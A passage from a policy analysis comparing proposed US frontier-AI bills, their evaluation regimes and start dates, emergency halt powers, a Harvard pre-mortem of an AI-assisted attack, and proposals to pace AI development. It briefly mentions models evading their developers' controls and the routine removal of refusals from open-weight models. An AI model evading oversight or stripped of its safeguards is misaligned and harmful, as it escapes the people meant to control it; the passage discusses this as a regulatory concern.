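Required safeguards cost more and can prevent harm directly, but a developer may install one that meets the rule without working in practice. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would make companies maintain a way to shut down their advanced systems. The Hugging Face attack showed that a switch doesn't help until someone realises it is needed.

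A halt protects people even if nobody knows how to make the model safe. Because a mistaken halt is expensive, drafters tend to set a very high threshold for ordering one. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Chemical weapons are not on this list, although Anthropic's own safety thresholds cover them. An official would also struggle to show that a risk was "imminent" before anyone had used the model, and the harm might have begun by the time there was enough evidence.

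A sensible rule would impose stricter requirements as the evidence of risk gets stronger. Training compute is enough reason to require a report. A worrying test result justifies stronger safeguards, and if the developer can't show that these work, the regulator should be able to stop the model without waiting for proof of imminent disaster.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft of the SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and a Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of FRONTIER would have replaced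 the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

| | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main control | Power to block; no binding federal safety standards | Licence before release | Tests against federal standards before internal use and release |
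| Limit on the pace of progress | No | No | Regulator may set one |

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious. Under it, CAISI could make companies specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limits on the resources they put into developing new models. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which would effectively let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. Liability gives a company good reason to prevent a billion-dollar hack, but much less reason to worry about a disaster that would bankrupt it several times over.

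Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, described the emergency power as a targeted one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary would get this power almost at once. Most of the other measures would start 18 months later, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem.

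### One model under three laws

Suppose Congress enacts each bill on 1 March 2027. A large American company finishes training a model on 15 June. It wants to use the model for its own research from 1 July and release it on 1 September. Its tests can't rule out that the model could break into a power company's control systems.

If FRONTIER's duties already apply, and the revised bill keeps the July version's yearly audit, the company files its reports and continues its work. An auditor who visited in April saw the previous model and will not return until April 2028. By then, about six newer models will each have been the leading model in turn. The company has no federal safety standard to meet, so the release goes ahead unless the Commerce Department blocks it.

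Under MONITOR, the company can't release the model on 1 September without approval. But requiring a licence for release doesn't by itself prevent internal use, so the company may spend July and August using the model to build its successor. A slow licensing process would lengthen this period, and the company would have less reason to mind the delay if the model was most valuable for internal use.

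A fully working SAFE AI Act would deal with this model best. Government evaluators would already be inside the company and would test the model in June, before the research began. They could demand better safeguards or limit how fast the company's models improved. But with an 18-month delay, most of these duties would start on 1 September 2028, a year after the release.

In the summer of 2027 the Commerce Secretary would therefore have the power to stop the model but no evaluators to assess whether that was necessary. The Secretary would have to rely on state incident reports, voluntary tests and the company's account. The full rules would cover a model finished in June 2027 only if Congress had passed the bill by December 2025, a year before the sponsors published a draft.

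The other two regulators would also need time to license evaluators. The last column below is based on an assumed 12 months for FRONTIER and MONITOR and the 18 months given in the SAFE draft.

| Law | If all duties apply at once | If the main duties start late |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Reports; release unless the government blocks it | Released without the new federal checks |
| MONITOR | Internal use in July; release only with a licence | Released without a licence, or held until March 2028 |
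| SAFE AI Act | Government tests before internal use and release | Used and released without the tests; emergency order possible |

Any licensing law has to settle whether companies can release models before anyone can issue licences, and the uncertain result for MONITOR comes from this question. Requiring a licence from the start works as a temporary ban, while allowing free release until the system is ready gives companies a reason to hurry.

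Congress could start different duties at different times. Government access and incident reporting could begin within weeks, since NPR reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are already expanding their work with outside evaluators. These early duties would give the official with the emergency power somebody inside the company who could warn them. Safety standards and limits on the pace of progress could follow later because they need more preparation.

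Enactment by March 2027 is also optimistic. Trump opposes new regulation. Lau and colleagues count 56 Democratic senators and at least 259 Democratic House members in the new Congress. Even if all of them backed a bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override a veto. The old Congress also moved slowly. In September, Representative Jay Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, told a conference that the bill might get a hearing in November and that a combined package could reach the House floor in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

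### Laws for the week after a disaster

Even if lawmakers can't pass a strong bill now, they can shorten the next delay by having one drafted in advance. On a November podcast, Rob Wiblin of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours guessed that Congress couldn't override a veto without another shock at least as big as the Hugging Face attack. After such a shock, he said, willingness to act might be 10 or 100 times greater. He wants people to draft excellent legislation now, while they have time to think.

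Wiblin expects the politics to change too. Today's proposals are designed to improve safety with as little interference as possible, but after a serious disaster, voters may want more of it. The lawmakers involved will know less about AI on average, and they will have to explain the law to an angry public in one sentence. He thinks the better-informed groups will settle on "ban superintelligence".

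That slogan would be hard to turn into law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a permanent ban on systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans. A court would have to decide which humans and which tasks count. Existing models beat most people at some kinds of mathematics but fail at things a child can do. A draft law prepared for a crisis needs a definition that officials can test, and it needs revising every few months as models change. The draft could, for instance, leave the exact capability levels to a schedule that the regulator updates.

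CAISI, the federal testing body, can also prepare before a new law passes. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* explains that Congress has never authorised CAISI, which exists by executive decision. A draft from June would have authorised it, with $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. Wiblin suggests funding CAISI through a bill that keeps the government running, such as the yearly defence bill, because a president finds those hard to veto. Funding CAISI may be the most useful preparation, since every federal bill under discussion needs people who can test models or supervise those who do. Congress can also question company staff under oath without a new statute. Wiblin would ask what models the companies are training now and whether they have left embarrassing safety results unpublished.

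### Harvard's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and work out why. In October 2026 researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center applied the method to a hypothetical AI-assisted terrorist attack large enough to count as a catastrophe under several AI laws. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that they hoped to help prevent such an attack, or at least to better inform the debate afterwards so that another attack doesn't happen.

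Casper expects the attack to involve biology, chemistry or hacking. The model used would probably have openly available weights or be a closed model with poor safeguards. A closed model's developer can filter dangerous research out of the training data, train the model to refuse, monitor conversations and block suspicious users. Casper thinks a developer that does all of this well can make its model very, but not perfectly, secure.

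Open models are much harder to protect than closed ones. Casper says they stay about six months behind, and he expected an open model with the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas. Users routinely modify open models to remove their refusals, and about 15,000 of these modified models are publicly available on Hugging Face.

This is awkward for all three bills, which focus on a few leading companies. If the six-month gap holds, a law that takes effect 18 months after a dangerous ability first appears will come about a year after an open model has the same ability. But the gap also gives officials perhaps six months after a closed model gains a dangerous ability to warn hospitals, fix software and decide what to require of developers who plan to publish weights. Officials can plan this response without knowing which company will publish the open model.

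### Slowing down when rivals don't

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. A company can take the first step alone, as Anthropic promised to do. The other two need competitors to agree, and coordination between companies could conflict with competition law unless the government permits it.

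Amodei's outline of 30 November adds legal force. He wants independent testers with "employee-like access", government power to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance further. He still opposes a full pause, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Common Dreams reports that AI safety experts thought his plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and Casar renewed his call for a ban. The rivalry Amodei describes also limits his own plan, because slowing down reduces the lead over authoritarian states, and the slowdown can't continue once that lead is gone.

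If the United States is six months ahead, its rival never slows down, and each 90-day wait delays American companies by the full 90 days, two waits would use up the lead. The actual delay should be shorter, because companies could keep improving models in other ways while they waited. The lead also depends partly on how much rivals can steal. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China's government is stealing weights from American companies, in which case racing ahead would also supply it with better models. Stronger security would help protect the lead and allow a longer slowdown.

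For this reason, Wiblin wants a law that makes companies secure their weights before they train more powerful models. He also thinks both parties would support tighter controls on chip exports to China, which could strengthen the American position in any treaty talks. The controls might instead convince China that the United States wants to win the race rather than slow it. Congress could reduce that danger by writing the offer into the law as a stricter speed limit that takes effect once other countries accept it too and let inspectors check compliance.
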